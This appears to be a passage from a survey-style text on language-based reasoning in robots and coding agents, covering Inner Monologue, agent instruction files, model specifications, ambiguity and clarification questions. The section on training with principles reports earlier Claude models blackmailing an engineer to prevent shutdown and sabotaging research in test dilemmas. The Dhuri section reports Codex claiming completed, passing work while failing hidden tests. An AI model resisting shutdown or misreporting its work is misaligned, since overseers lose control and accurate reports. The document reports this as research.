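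SayCan added each chosen skill to the plan whether or not it had worked, so after the robot dropped a sponge, the language model continued as if the sponge were in the gripper. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) fixed this by adding the outcome to the model's input. After each step, the input included a report on whether the skill had succeeded and, in some versions, a list of visible objects or an answer from a person. When a robot arm failed to lift a purple block and a person told the model that the block was too heavy, the model proposed finding a lighter one.

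Huang and colleagues tested this in the SayCan kitchen over 120 trials, deliberately making skills fail in some of them. SayCan alone completed 30.8% of the tasks. Adding success reports raised this to 48.7%, and adding object lists as well raised it to 60.4%. Feedback helped most on the disrupted tasks. When these combined driving around with handling objects, SayCan never succeeded, while the version with both kinds of feedback succeeded 75% of the time.

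A person supplied the object lists in the kitchen, so that result shows how much good descriptions help, but not whether a machine could have written them. A smaller experiment with a robot arm at a table used automatic recognition. Success rose from 20% for a version that looked at the scene only once to 90% with both kinds of feedback, though each task was run only ten times. The language model sometimes ignored the verbal feedback and generated steps that involved picking up objects that were not there.

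### Embodied chain of thought

SayCan and Inner Monologue use one network for language and others for movement. A vision-language-action model handles both in a single network, normally without writing anything before it moves. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) describes how to make such a model write about the task, the current subtask, the relevant objects and the direction in which the arm should go before each movement. The model then uses this text as part of the input for computing the movement, just as it would use earlier lines of a chain of thought to produce later ones.

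Recordings of robot arms used as training data contain images and movements but no thoughts, so another model has to write the thoughts afterwards. For *Emma-X* (2024), researchers showed Google's Gemini model segments of a successful recording and asked which subtask the arm was performing in each and why. When the gripper approached a pot, Gemini labelled the subtask "Positioning over pot cover" and explained that the arm had to be above the cover to grasp it. For *HALO* (2026), researchers told a model that it was the robot's onboard controller and had it explain its "internal decision-making logic" in the first person, from a log of movements that the arm had already made.

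These explanations are reconstructions by a system that did not make the movements. A robot trained on them learns to produce a movement along with text that could explain it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the text causes the movement.

The thoughts in such training data also must not rely on information the robot lacks. A thought like "I have already opened the drawer" is useless for training if the robot has no memory of opening it. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) therefore uses a prompt that requires reasons that can be inferred from the current image alone. In that system, a separate high-level model receives the history of images and past commands and sends the robot its next subtask in words. *EgoLAP* (2026) puts some of the history into the text itself, as completed, current and next subtasks, but its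 prompt includes an instruction not to let past actions override what the camera shows.

### Which layer is in words?

In *Guide, Think, Act* (Ling, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a small vision-language model reasons in both English and image coordinates. It first breaks the instruction into subtasks in English, then writes the coordinates of the target object and of the point where the gripper should touch it. Finally, it writes the gripper's path as a series of coordinates. All of this is text in the sense that the model produces it token by token and a person can inspect it, though the coordinates make sense only when drawn on the image. A user can also mark a point, a box or a path on the camera image, and the model takes the mark into account in its reasoning.

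A second, purely numerical network produces the movements. It receives the first model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that model computed internally while writing, rather than the text. These reflect the words but can contain more information, so someone who reads the reasoning sees only part of what the second network receives. The second network also receives the wrist camera's view and the arm's current position, which the first model does not. Writing takes too long to repeat for every movement, so the second network runs much faster than the first and reuses the latest hidden states until new ones arrive.

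Google DeepMind has put written reasoning in two places, one of which is its 2025 action model. The technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) gives an example of the model's written thoughts from sorting laundry: "move gripper to the left so that it is closer to the clothes". With this writing switched on, the robot got considerably further in multi-step tasks. The report attributes the improvement to the written step, which splits one hard translation, from "sort the clothes by colour" to motor commands, into two easier ones.

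The other place is a separate planning model that sits above the action model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the July 2026 version, in which the planner watches live video, talks with people and works out the steps. Developers register the action model with it as a tool, alongside others such as navigation software and web search, and the planner calls whichever it needs. It also has to recognise when a step is finished, but its judgement of progress is still rough. When asked to place a video frame in one of five bands of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%, it was right 57.4% of the time.

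The planner therefore works with language and program calls, and the action model below it produces the motor commands. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes this division but doesn't specify whether the new action model still generates its own thoughts, as its predecessor did. Google DeepMind has since released another action model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as the company's most capable.

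Self-driving cars have a similar arrangement. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, a driving model from 2025, writes a short account of which manoeuvre is needed, such as slowing down or giving way, and what in the scene calls for it. A numerical decoder generates the exact path the car should follow over the next few seconds.

### Robots that talk to themselves

Before large language models were available, a separate group of researchers took the idea of reasoning in words from psychology. The engineer Pentti Haikonen argued in *Natural language in robot brains*, a chapter of his book *Robot Brains*, that a robot which uses language naturally may need silent inner speech, since people have it and use it partly to rehearse what they will say aloud. He was more concerned with grounding than with reasoning. He held that a robot can't understand a command unless it can associate the words with real situations,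 so a designer should begin with the mechanisms that attach meaning to what the robot perceives. Engineers built language agents in the opposite order, training the language model on text first and connecting it to cameras and motors later.

Antonio Chella and Arianna Pipitone, roboticists at the University of Palermo, built inner speech into Pepper, a humanoid robot, and published an experiment with it in 2021. Pepper and a person laid a table together, following etiquette rules the robot had been given. Some of the person's requests broke the rules, such as a request to put the napkin in the wrong place. In one condition Pepper simply responded. In the other it talked through the conflict aloud, asking itself what the rule was and whether the person might be confused, and checked the request with the person before acting. Pepper completed more of the tasks when it talked to itself.

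Pepper spoke its inner speech aloud, so its human partner could hear it. Some of the improvement may have occurred because the partner knew what the problem was and could respond to it, not because the robot reasoned differently.

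## Is an agent that reasons in natural language easier to program?

Someone had to give the robot Pepper the rules of etiquette before it could lay a table. In a language agent, such a rule can be one line of English, such as "Put the napkin to the left of the fork", which the program places in the model's input. A person can change the rule by editing that line. Many software developers already work this way. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public code projects that contain an instruction file for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.

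### The case for English

The person who knows what an agent should do is often not a programmer. A ward nurse knows when patients sleep and which deliveries can't wait. If a delivery robot takes its rules in English, she can write them herself and check whether they match what she meant. Volunteers could likewise enter ConceptNet's facts in English, while Cyc needed trained logicians.

An edit also takes effect as soon as the program loads the new text. A habit that a neural network has learned from examples is stored in its weights, where nobody can simply open a file and correct it, so the designers usually have to collect new examples and retrain the network.

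English also lets the writer add exceptions and reasons without defining a vocabulary first. Someone can write, "Use the lift, except during visiting hours, because families with prams need it." The reason may help in a case the writer didn't foresee. If several wheelchair users arrive before visiting hours, a model that takes the reason into account may leave the lift to them.

One sentence can change an agent's behaviour without any training. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested a rule that every new or modified function, a named block of code, must begin with the comment `// @tracked`. Without an instruction file, Anthropic's agent Claude Code wrote this comment in none of 524 functions. With a 250-line file that had the rule near the top, it did so in 67.7% of them. The agent still failed to follow a simple, unambiguous rule about a third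 of the time.

### Dijkstra's objection

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Dijkstra (1979) doubted that a machine that understood English would make programmers' lives easier, though he accepted that it would take over part of their work.

Dijkstra's main argument is that a formal text has to satisfy a few simple rules, which exclude a great deal of nonsense before anyone uses the text. For example, a programmer who misspells the name of a variable will often get an error message. English has no similar check, so "Keep the corridors clear at all times, and wait in the corridor between deliveries" is grammatical even though no robot can obey both instructions. Dijkstra thought that our native languages feel natural because they make it easy to go on "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". Writing in English therefore saves effort at first, but the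 writer has to make that effort later to find the mistakes.

He also rejected the idea that a person and a machine divide a fixed amount of work between them. Communicating takes work too, so a new way of communicating can give both of them more to do. He argued that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, whereas modern symbols let schoolchildren do what once took genius.

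Language models have made part of this argument out of date. Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in English would be as hard to build as to use, but such machines now exist, and beginners get useful results from them within minutes. They also tolerate small mistakes. "Do not distrub patients" works as well as the correct spelling, while a misspelt variable name can stop a program.

The drawback of this tolerance is that when a rule has two readings, the model may guess which one the writer meant and carry on without reporting the ambiguity. A person can prompt it to search the rules for contradictions, which no machine could do in 1979, but it isn't guaranteed to find them all. Formal notation doesn't guarantee sensible instructions either. Dijkstra himself wrote that a computer could still carry out nonsensical ones, and code that runs without errors can send every delivery to the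 wrong ward. But code does rule out in advance some mistakes that English allows.

### One rule for a hospital robot

Suppose a hospital gives its delivery robot the rule "Do not disturb patients." On the first afternoon, the robot speaks quietly and stays out of rooms where people are asleep, so the staff are satisfied. Over the next few weeks, they find four cases that the rule doesn't settle.

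| Case | What the rule leaves open | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse sends medicine at 3 a.m. to a patient who is asleep. | Whether the delivery matters more than sleep | "Do not disturb patients, unless a nurse has marked the delivery urgent." |
| A patient with a walking frame is blocking the corridor. | Whether asking her to move counts as disturbing her | Add: "You may ask a patient to make way, once and quietly." |
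| The robot passes a patient lying on the floor. | Whether to leave him in peace | Add: "This rule is there to let patients rest. If someone may be hurt, call a nurse at once." |
| An urgent delivery arrives while a doctor is examining the patient. | Whether "urgent" allows the robot to interrupt | Add: "If the door is closed, wait outside and message the nurse, even if the delivery is urgent." |

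The last revision undoes the first, because patients sleep with their doors closed and the robot now waits outside with the 3 a.m. medicine. The staff have to change the last sentence again, to "If the examination light above the door is on, wait outside and message the nurse, even if the delivery is urgent." They will notice the problem in time only if they retest the old cases after each edit.

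A programmer might write the part about entering rooms like this:

```python
def may_enter(room, delivery):
    if room.exam_light_on:
        return False
    if delivery.urgent:
        return True
    return not room.patient_asleep
```

The function is about as short as the English, but it covers less. Handling the corridor and the fall would each take more code, and the fall would also need software that recognises a person on the floor. The English sentence about someone who "may be hurt" could also cover a patient clutching his chest or a visitor who has fainted. The programmer must also decide what `patient_asleep` means before the robot's first delivery, perhaps "lights off and no movement for ten minutes", a decision the staff could put off with the English rule.

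The code takes less effort to check than the English rule. The function depends on three yes-or-no facts, so there are $2^3 = 8$ possible situations, and a programmer can test all of them in a moment. The results will be the same every time. These tests establish what the robot will do with the sensors' reports, though not whether the sensors are right about who is asleep. The English rule has no complete list of situations, so the staff can only test samples. To be 95% confident that the robot breaks the rule in fewer than 1% of cases, they would need about 299 representative trials in a row without a failure, because $0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$. After an edit to the rule or an update to the model, the old trials are only weak evidence of how the robot will behave.

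It is therefore much easier to write a first instruction that works in English, but it can be harder to make the behaviour dependable.

### What happens to requirements nobody wrote down

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction. Someone who wants one travel plan can stop revising the prompt (the text that tells a model what to do) as soon as it produces a good plan, but a company building a travel adviser needs a prompt that works for requests the company has never seen.

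To find out what models do when a prompt leaves requirements out, they collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt in the main test stated ten of the requirements for its task and omitted the other ten, and they checked the answers against both groups. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This figure was highest for formatting requirements, at 70.7%. It was 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather. Most of the hospital's revisions are conditional in this way.

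A model that correctly guesses what a prompt leaves unstated may stop doing so after an update. When Yang and colleagues tested the same prompts on newer versions of a model, those versions met 5.9% of the unstated requirements more than 20% less reliably, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. Because the prompt hadn't changed, its author would have had no reason to look for a problem.

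Stating every requirement in the prompt did not fully solve the problem. Models met 98.7% of requirements on average when a prompt contained only one. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0%, and accuracy fell even on some requirements that did not obviously conflict with any other. Yang and colleagues got better results with a program that searched for the most useful subset of requirements to state, which raised accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. But the program needs an automatic check for every requirement, so somebody still has to work out what each one means in practice.

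These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the percentages will have changed since. Tests of instruction files in 2026 show that newer agents still don't follow written rules reliably.

### Do coding agents follow their instruction files?

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) took rules from the instruction files of real projects and wrote scripts to check whether agents had followed them when changing the code. Average compliance across 2,053 rules was 59.8%, but few rules were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the rules in every relevant change and never followed another 37.3%.

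Some of this split comes from small samples, since half the rules had three or fewer relevant changes. But among rules with at least five, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other. A developer who sees a rule work a few times may therefore have good reason to trust it, while another rule in the same file has no effect.

The study also shows that checking English rules takes a lot of work. Voria and colleagues began with 6,552 rules that looked checkable, and language models produced an acceptable script for 62.9% of them. When one researcher inspected 94 of these scripts, only 71.3% tested what the rule required. A common fault was to treat an example in the rule as a requirement, which made some agents look less obedient than they were. Other scripts were too lenient. Some clear rules, such as "run the linter" (a program that looks for untidy code), could not be checked at all because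 following them leaves no trace in the finished files.

Developers also have no obvious way to repair a rule that an agent ignores. McMillan ran 1,650 sessions and varied the features that developers usually adjust. Compliance with the `// @tracked` rule stayed between 60% and 68% whether the file had 25 lines or 500, and moving the rule from top to bottom made no detectable difference. The task mattered far more, with compliance at 84.4% when the agent built a button and 45.1% when it reorganised a sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on, though not steadily. These figures come mainly from Claude Sonnet 4.6. A newer model, Opus 4.7, reached about 82% when it produced code, but it ran on a different version of the software, so the model may not be the only reason. A programmer can usually trace a fault in code to a particular line, but here compliance varied with the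 task even when the text was the same.

Gloaguen and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about whether agents follow instructions. Their agents used the tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. This is compatible with McMillan's result, since a sentence can make a behaviour much more frequent without producing it every time.

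Following the instructions did not noticeably improve the agents' performance. Gloaguen and colleagues ran four agents on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written instruction files. The files raised the success rate by 2.4%, which could easily be chance, and increased costs by up to 19%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no measurable effect on success in 288 runs with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The nearest misses involved faulty or poorly chosen designs, which no fact in the instruction file would have fixed.

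The evidence on speed is mixed. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), the median task took 70 seconds with a file and 99 without, and the agents wrote less text. The contents of the file may explain part of the disagreement. Many files describe how a project is organised, which agents can find out themselves, and Gloaguen and colleagues found that these overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner. Khatri describes a more useful line, a warning that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes. With the warning in its input, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, although this comes from only a handful of tasks. English instructions seem most useful for facts and preferences that the agent could not easily discover, and they do little for skills it lacks.

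### When written principles conflict

In one of McMillan's tests, compliance with the `// @tracked` rule hardly changed when a second file contradicted it. A conflict can do more damage when it concerns what the code should do. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a 278-word file that included two reasonable rules. One was to do exactly what the task asked, and the other was to add idempotency keys, labels that let a server recognise a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. The tasks didn't ask for these keys, so the two rules conflicted.

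Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex added the keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, although it failed more than half of the hidden ones. Codex's own tests did pass, because they matched its reading of the rules. Dhuri wrote the hidden tests to favour the task, so someone who cared more about the keys might have scored Codex as correct. The sample is also small, since the 11 steps came from four projects. But Dhuri had not planned the conflict, which shows how easily an author can miss one, even on a single page.

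Developers of language models face this problem with much longer documents. A developer writes a model specification, or constitution, to set out how its models should behave and which principles should guide them. Developers use it to produce or judge training examples, and can also put principles directly into a model's input at run time.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for gaps in model specifications by generating over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other and giving them to twelve models. They reasoned that models trained on a specification should respond alike where its guidance is clear, so strong disagreement may indicate a problem in the text. Three of the twelve models then judged the answers of the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. One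 judge, OpenAI's o3, was also among the five. The share of requests on which all five failed was 0.7% where they disagreed least and 9.7% where they disagreed most.

Poor training could also make all five fail, so Zhang and colleagues read some of the cases. They found real contradictions between principles. One requires the model to assume that users have good intentions, while others require it to withhold dangerous information. When a request for such information could come from a legitimate researcher, the model violates a principle whether it answers or refuses.

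The three judges often disagreed too. Pairs of them reached the same verdict in 68% to 77% of cases, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. One judge approved the resulting plan because everything in it was true, while another rejected it because omitting established theories conflicts with factual accuracy. Both are sensible readings of a principle about being factual. Such disputes will be rarer in ordinary use because the requests were deliberately difficult, but people most need an answer from the document in difficult cases.

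### Training on written principles

A longer list of rules can't settle every case in advance, so developers also try to teach models the reasons behind the rules. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of training text work best for this. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time in tests that covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

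The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI's answers also discussed the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. The AI made the right choice in both sets, so the difference came from the explanations.

They then tried examples that looked much less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice instead of acting. Training on 3 million tokens of these examples reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, the same rate as with 85 million tokens of the best earlier dilemma examples. The model trained on advice also did better in a separate audit that covered other kinds of misbehaviour. Claude drafted the advice, then revised it with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in its input. Without that revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

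In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers don't know which features of the stories were responsible. The models also gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", which suggests they had learned some of the constitution as facts about a character without fully adopting it. The tests cover only a limited range of situations, so a low score doesn't show that a model will apply the principles everywhere.

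Principles that a model learns in training can influence its behaviour even when they are not in its input, but they are harder to edit. Anthropic's constitution is written in English, but its effect on the trained model lies in the weights, which are not in natural language. If Anthropic changes a sentence in the document, the existing model will behave as before until someone retrains it or adds the new sentence to its input.

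## What does the ambiguity of language cost an agent?

The hospital's rule about disturbing patients failed mostly because it left things out. An instruction that seems complete can also fail if its words fit two different actions and the robot carries out the wrong one. People rarely notice such double meanings because the situation usually makes the intended one obvious, but an agent may lack the information that made it obvious to the speaker.

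### Ways to misread an instruction

| Problem | Instruction | What the robot has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Word sense | "Dust the board." | Whether to wipe dust off the board or sprinkle flour on it |
| Attachment | "Pick up the cup with the lid." | Whether the lid identifies the cup or is a second thing to pick up |
| Quantifier scope | "Take every visitor to a meeting room." | Whether the visitors share one room |
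| Reference | "Put it there." | Which object, and which place |
| Vagueness | "Clean this table thoroughly." | How clean is clean enough |
| Missing detail | "Flip the pancake." | Which tool to use |

An attachment ambiguity arises when a phrase can belong to more than one part of the sentence. A scope ambiguity arises when quantifiers, words such as "every", "most" and "a", can be read in more than one order. If an instruction mentions "every visitor" and "a meeting room", reading "a meeting room" first gives one room for everybody, while reading "every visitor" first allows a different room for each. Negation can also be ambiguous. Given "Call security if all the doors aren't locked", a robot might call when even one door is unlocked, or only when every door is.

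Grammar often doesn't determine what a pronoun refers to. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot that is told that an apple and bottled water are on the counter, that "it" is rotten, and to throw "it" away. To throw away the right thing, the robot needs to know that apples rot and water doesn't.

When an instruction leaves out a detail, a robot may have to make several decisions that the speaker never thought about. *Controlled Natural Languages for Language Generation in Artificial Cognition* (Kirk, Nyga and Beetz, 2014) uses the example "Flip the pancake", taken from a recipe. A robot has to work out which utensil to use, where to hold it, which part of it to slide under the pancake and where to flip the pancake from. A human cook fills in all of this from experience.

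One instruction can be both ambiguous and vague. In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) give the example "Move closer to the table", which is ambiguous if the room has two tables and vague about how close is close enough. They also describe a robot that is told to fetch the toy car from under the table but can't see whether the car is there. If the instruction is clear, the robot should go and look instead of asking what the person meant.

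Sun and colleagues complain that researchers use "ambiguity" for all of these. Ren and colleagues, for example, count "a few blocks" as an ambiguity about numbers, although "a few" is vague. A robot's success rate on "ambiguous" instructions may therefore combine results on several different problems.

### How readings multiply

"Wipe the cup on the tray" has two readings. The robot can wipe the cup that is on the tray, or use the tray as the place to do the wiping. If the speaker adds "with the cloth", there are five:

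1. Use the cloth to wipe the cup that is on the tray.
2. Use the cloth to wipe the cup, and do it on the tray.
3. Wipe the cup, and do it on the tray that has a cloth.
4. Wipe the cup that is on the tray and has a cloth with it.
5. Wipe the cup that is on the tray that has a cloth.

A third phrase, such as "by the sink", brings the number to 14, and a fourth, such as "in the kitchen", to 42. Church and Patil, in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity* (1982), showed that these counts follow the Catalan numbers, which give the number of ways to bracket a string of items. For $n$ trailing phrases after an ordinary verb, the number of readings is

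$$R(n) = \frac{1}{n+2}\binom{2n+2}{n+1}.$$

The verb "put" allows fewer readings, because one of the prepositional phrases has to supply the destination. "Put the block in the box on the table" has two readings, and a third phrase raises the number to 5 and a fourth to 14. The counts from Church and Patil's parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, matched the mathematics. The parser produced 4,862 structures for a noun followed by nine such phrases.

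Quantifiers can multiply readings even faster. A sentence with $n$ quantifiers allows up to $n!$ orders of them, which is 2 for two quantifiers and 6 for three. Hobbs, in *An Improper Treatment of Quantification in Ordinary English* (1983), gives a sentence about politicians fooling most of the people most of the time, with five quantifiers and 120 readings. For any two of these readings, we can describe a world in which one is true and the other is false.

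The structure of a sentence often rules out some orders of its quantifiers. "Every nurse on a ward must approve most deliveries" has three quantifiers, which can be ordered six ways, but it has only five readings. In the impossible reading, the ward would have to change with each delivery even after one had picked a particular nurse. In *An Algorithm for Generating Quantifier Scopings* (1987), Hobbs and Shieber give a procedure that omits such readings. For one of their sentences with five quantifiers, it produces 42 readings instead of 120.

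Someone who hears "Wipe the cup on the tray with the cloth" will probably notice only one reading. A program that translates English into logic has to pick one of the possible structures, because each becomes a different formula. With a language model, the context in the input usually favours the sensible meaning, and the model neither lists the readings nor keeps a record of the alternatives. The number of possible readings is therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent will go wrong, but it reflects how much the agent relies on context and general knowledge to find the right meaning.

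### Why ambiguity is usually cheap

Context is so dependable that ambiguity may even be an advantage. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, argue that any efficient language will be ambiguous. They measure a listener's uncertainty about the intended meaning as entropy, in bits:

$$H[M] = -\sum_{m} P(m)\log_2 P(m)$$

Suppose "glasses" means spectacles half the time and tumblers the other half. Without any context, the listener's uncertainty is one bit. If the conversation always makes one of the two meanings 95% likely, the uncertainty falls to about 0.29 bits. In general, if a context $C$ is informative about the meaning $M$, then $H[M \mid C]$ is smaller than $H[M]$. An efficient speaker supplies only the information that the context doesn't, so the words look ambiguous to anyone who reads them without the context.

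Ambiguity also lets people reuse the words that are easiest to say. In English, German and Dutch, Piantadosi and colleagues found that words with several meanings tend to be short, common and made of familiar sound patterns. Speakers make little effort to avoid double meanings. In an experiment they cite, people said "small bat" if a larger bat was also present, but were much less likely to say "baseball bat" if the other bat was an animal. Someone giving orders to a robot will probably miss such an ambiguity too.

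Piantadosi and colleagues conclude that real confusion is rare enough to ignore, at least as an approximation. That is reasonable for conversation, where one more sentence often clears up a misunderstanding, but a robot may already have moved something by the time anybody notices.

In *Language is only used for communication*, the linguist Peter Svenonius objects that Piantadosi and colleagues misunderstand Chomsky, who studies language as a biological capacity for structured computation. His objection concerns the purpose of language, so it does not affect their point about context.

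Varied wording might also be expected to confuse an agent. The makers of ConceptNet listed it among the drawbacks of storing knowledge in English. In *Language is Power*, Schwartz, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2019) tested its effect on agents that learned to play scenarios in the shooting game Doom. Some agents received the screen image, others a map of labelled objects, and others an English description that a program wrote from that map. For each part of the scene, the program picked one of ten sentence generators at random, so the same scene could produce very different text. In the most cluttered scenario, the descriptions averaged more than 250 words.

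The agents that read text generally scored higher than those that used images or maps, though in one scenario text had no clear advantage over maps. Schwartz and colleagues call the random wording "ambiguity", but their agents saw many sentences with the same meaning, which is the opposite of the problem with "glasses", a single word with two meanings. The experiment suggests that an agent can learn to cope with inconsistent phrasing in its description of the world. It is not evidence about descriptions that fit two situations, and the map ensured that the text was accurate.

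### When an agent reads its own notes

The efficiency argument assumes that speaker and listener have similar knowledge of language and the world, and can use the context equally well. This assumption is roughly true when a person in the room tells a robot what to do, but it often fails when an agent reads something it wrote earlier, as with the note about Maria's glasses.

In *Modeling Ambiguity in a Multi-Agent System* (2000), Monz calls a sentence semantically ambiguous if it has at least two readings that are not equivalent. Whether anyone perceives it as ambiguous depends on what the speaker and the hearers know in common. A speaker can safely use such a sentence if they all know that every other reading is false or adds nothing new, and know that the others know this too.

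Suppose a household robot's planning module writes the note "The machine has finished" at noon. Only the washing machine has been running, so any module with access to the morning's events can identify the machine. In the evening, the module that puts away dishes reads the note. It has no record of whether the dishwasher ran that morning, so it can't determine whether the plates are clean.

In Monz's example, the speaker doesn't realize that the sentence is ambiguous to the hearer, because the speaker doesn't know what the hearer knows. The planning module has the same problem, so it can reread its note at noon and find nothing wrong with it.

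The two situations also need different fixes. A person who gives an unclear order is usually still there to answer a question, but the language model call that produced an unclear note has already ended. The robot can ask its owner about "the machine", but the owner never saw the note and may not know what it referred to. Writing a more explicit note in the first place is easier. The program can also save a link from each note to the conversation or observation behind it, so that a later step can check what the note meant.

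Clearer notes are longer and take up more space in the model's input. Piantadosi and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in radio communication, where pilots say "Bravo" instead of "B" because noise can make the names of letters sound alike. The longer word takes more effort but leads to fewer mistakes.

### Fifty steps at 99%

An agent on a long job has to interpret something at almost every step. Suppose it interprets each step correctly with probability 0.99 and its errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through 50 steps without a misreading is

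$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605,$$

or about 60%. At 95% per step, the figure falls below 8%. For the agent to have a 90% chance of completing the whole job without a misreading, it would need to be right about 99.8% of the time at each step.

Real errors are not independent, partly because many steps rely on the same sentence. If all 50 steps depend on how the robot reads "the machine", it will get them all right or all wrong, and the chance of a clean run is 99%. If instead no job ever contains more than one error, a 1% error rate at each step spoils half of all jobs. The same error rate can therefore give any chance of a clean run from 50% to 99%, depending on how the errors are related.

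An error also changes the situation the agent must interpret next. Ren and colleagues point out that a robot's action at one step influences what it observes later. If a robot has put the wrong bowl in the microwave, the order "Take it out when it's hot" will also lead it to the wrong bowl.

An agent can notice some errors in time to correct them. A robot that has picked up the wrong cup may find that the lid doesn't fit and go back for the right one. The misreading then delays the job by a minute instead of ruining it, so even a correct estimate of the chance of an error-free run may understate the share of jobs that succeed.

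### When is a question worth asking?

A robot could avoid many errors by asking about every doubtful phrase, but its owner would soon stop using it. Whether a question is worthwhile depends on the robot's confidence $p$ in the best reading, the loss $L$ if that reading is wrong, and the loss $c$ from asking.

If the robot acts on its best reading, it is wrong with probability $1-p$ and then loses $L$, so its expected loss is $(1-p)L$. If it asks, and the answer settles the matter, it pays $c$. It should therefore ask when

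$$(1-p)\,L > c,$$

which is the same as asking when $p$ is below $1 - c/L$.

If a mistake wastes 50 minutes of somebody's time and a question takes 2, the threshold is 0.96. At a confidence of 0.90, the expected loss from acting is $0.10 \times 50 = 5$ minutes, so the robot should ask. At 0.97, the expected loss is 1.5 minutes, so the robot should go ahead.

Whether an agent should ask for clarification depends as much on the harm a wrong guess would do as on the agent's confidence. Ren and colleagues describe a robot that is told to "Place the bowl in the microwave" with a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire. If that mistake would be as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, the robot should ask unless it is more than 99.8% confident in its choice. If someone asks for a soft drink and would be equally happy with Coke or Sprite, a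 wrong guess does no harm, so the robot shouldn't ask even if it can't tell which one the person had in mind.

A robot that uses only probabilities can't distinguish harmful ambiguities from harmless ones. Kirk and colleagues' system asks a question when its leading candidates are too close in probability. When it gave a spatula and tongs a probability of 0.5 each for flipping the pancake, it reported both and asked, "What flips the pancake?" Asking was sensible if the tongs would tear the pancake, but the system had no estimate of the damage.

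The rule also assumes that the answer removes all doubt. If the answer would only raise the robot's confidence from $p$ to $q$, the question is worth asking when $(q-p)L > c$. A vague reply such as "the usual one" may not be worth the interruption. Sometimes the robot can find out with less trouble by looking around or by waiting for a later sentence to make the meaning clear. Church and Patil recommended in 1982 that a program put off a question until the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. A robot can wait only until it reaches a step it can't undo.

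The hardest quantity to obtain is $p$. A robot's confidence is calibrated if the readings it gives 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Suppose a robot reports 97% confidence but is right only 85% of the time. With the figures above, it would act because it calculates an expected loss of 1.5 minutes, but the true expected loss is 7.5 minutes.

### Robots that ask

In 2023, Ren and colleagues built KnowNo, a system to deal with unreliable confidence. A language model suggests four possible next steps, which the program labels A to D, and the program adds E for "an option not listed here". The program then reads the probability that the model gives to each letter. Ren and colleagues set a cut-off for these probabilities with a statistical method called conformal prediction. They calculated it from 400 example situations with known correct answers, so that the correct option would pass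 in, say, 85% of new situations. The robot keeps every option above the cut-off. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The steps of a long task are not independent, so the usual guarantee doesn't apply. Ren and colleagues instead calibrated whole sequences of steps, scoring each sequence by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step.

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which appeared in its input. It completed 38% of tasks without help and 74% with KnowNo, close to the target of 75%, but it asked for help in 92% of trials. In an office kitchen, KnowNo raised success from 51% to 76%, and the robot asked for help in 67% of trials. A weaker model can still reach the target, but it has to ask more often. GPT-3.5 would have needed help in 86% of the kitchen cases.

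The guarantee depends on the person answering correctly and on the text describing every relevant object. It also applies one error rate to all tasks, so a robot that fails 15% of the time meets an 85% target whether its failures are bringing the wrong drink or putting metal in the microwave. Sun and colleagues add that KnowNo overlooks vagueness. It chooses from a short list of options, which suits a choice between two bowls better than a decision about how thoroughly to clean.

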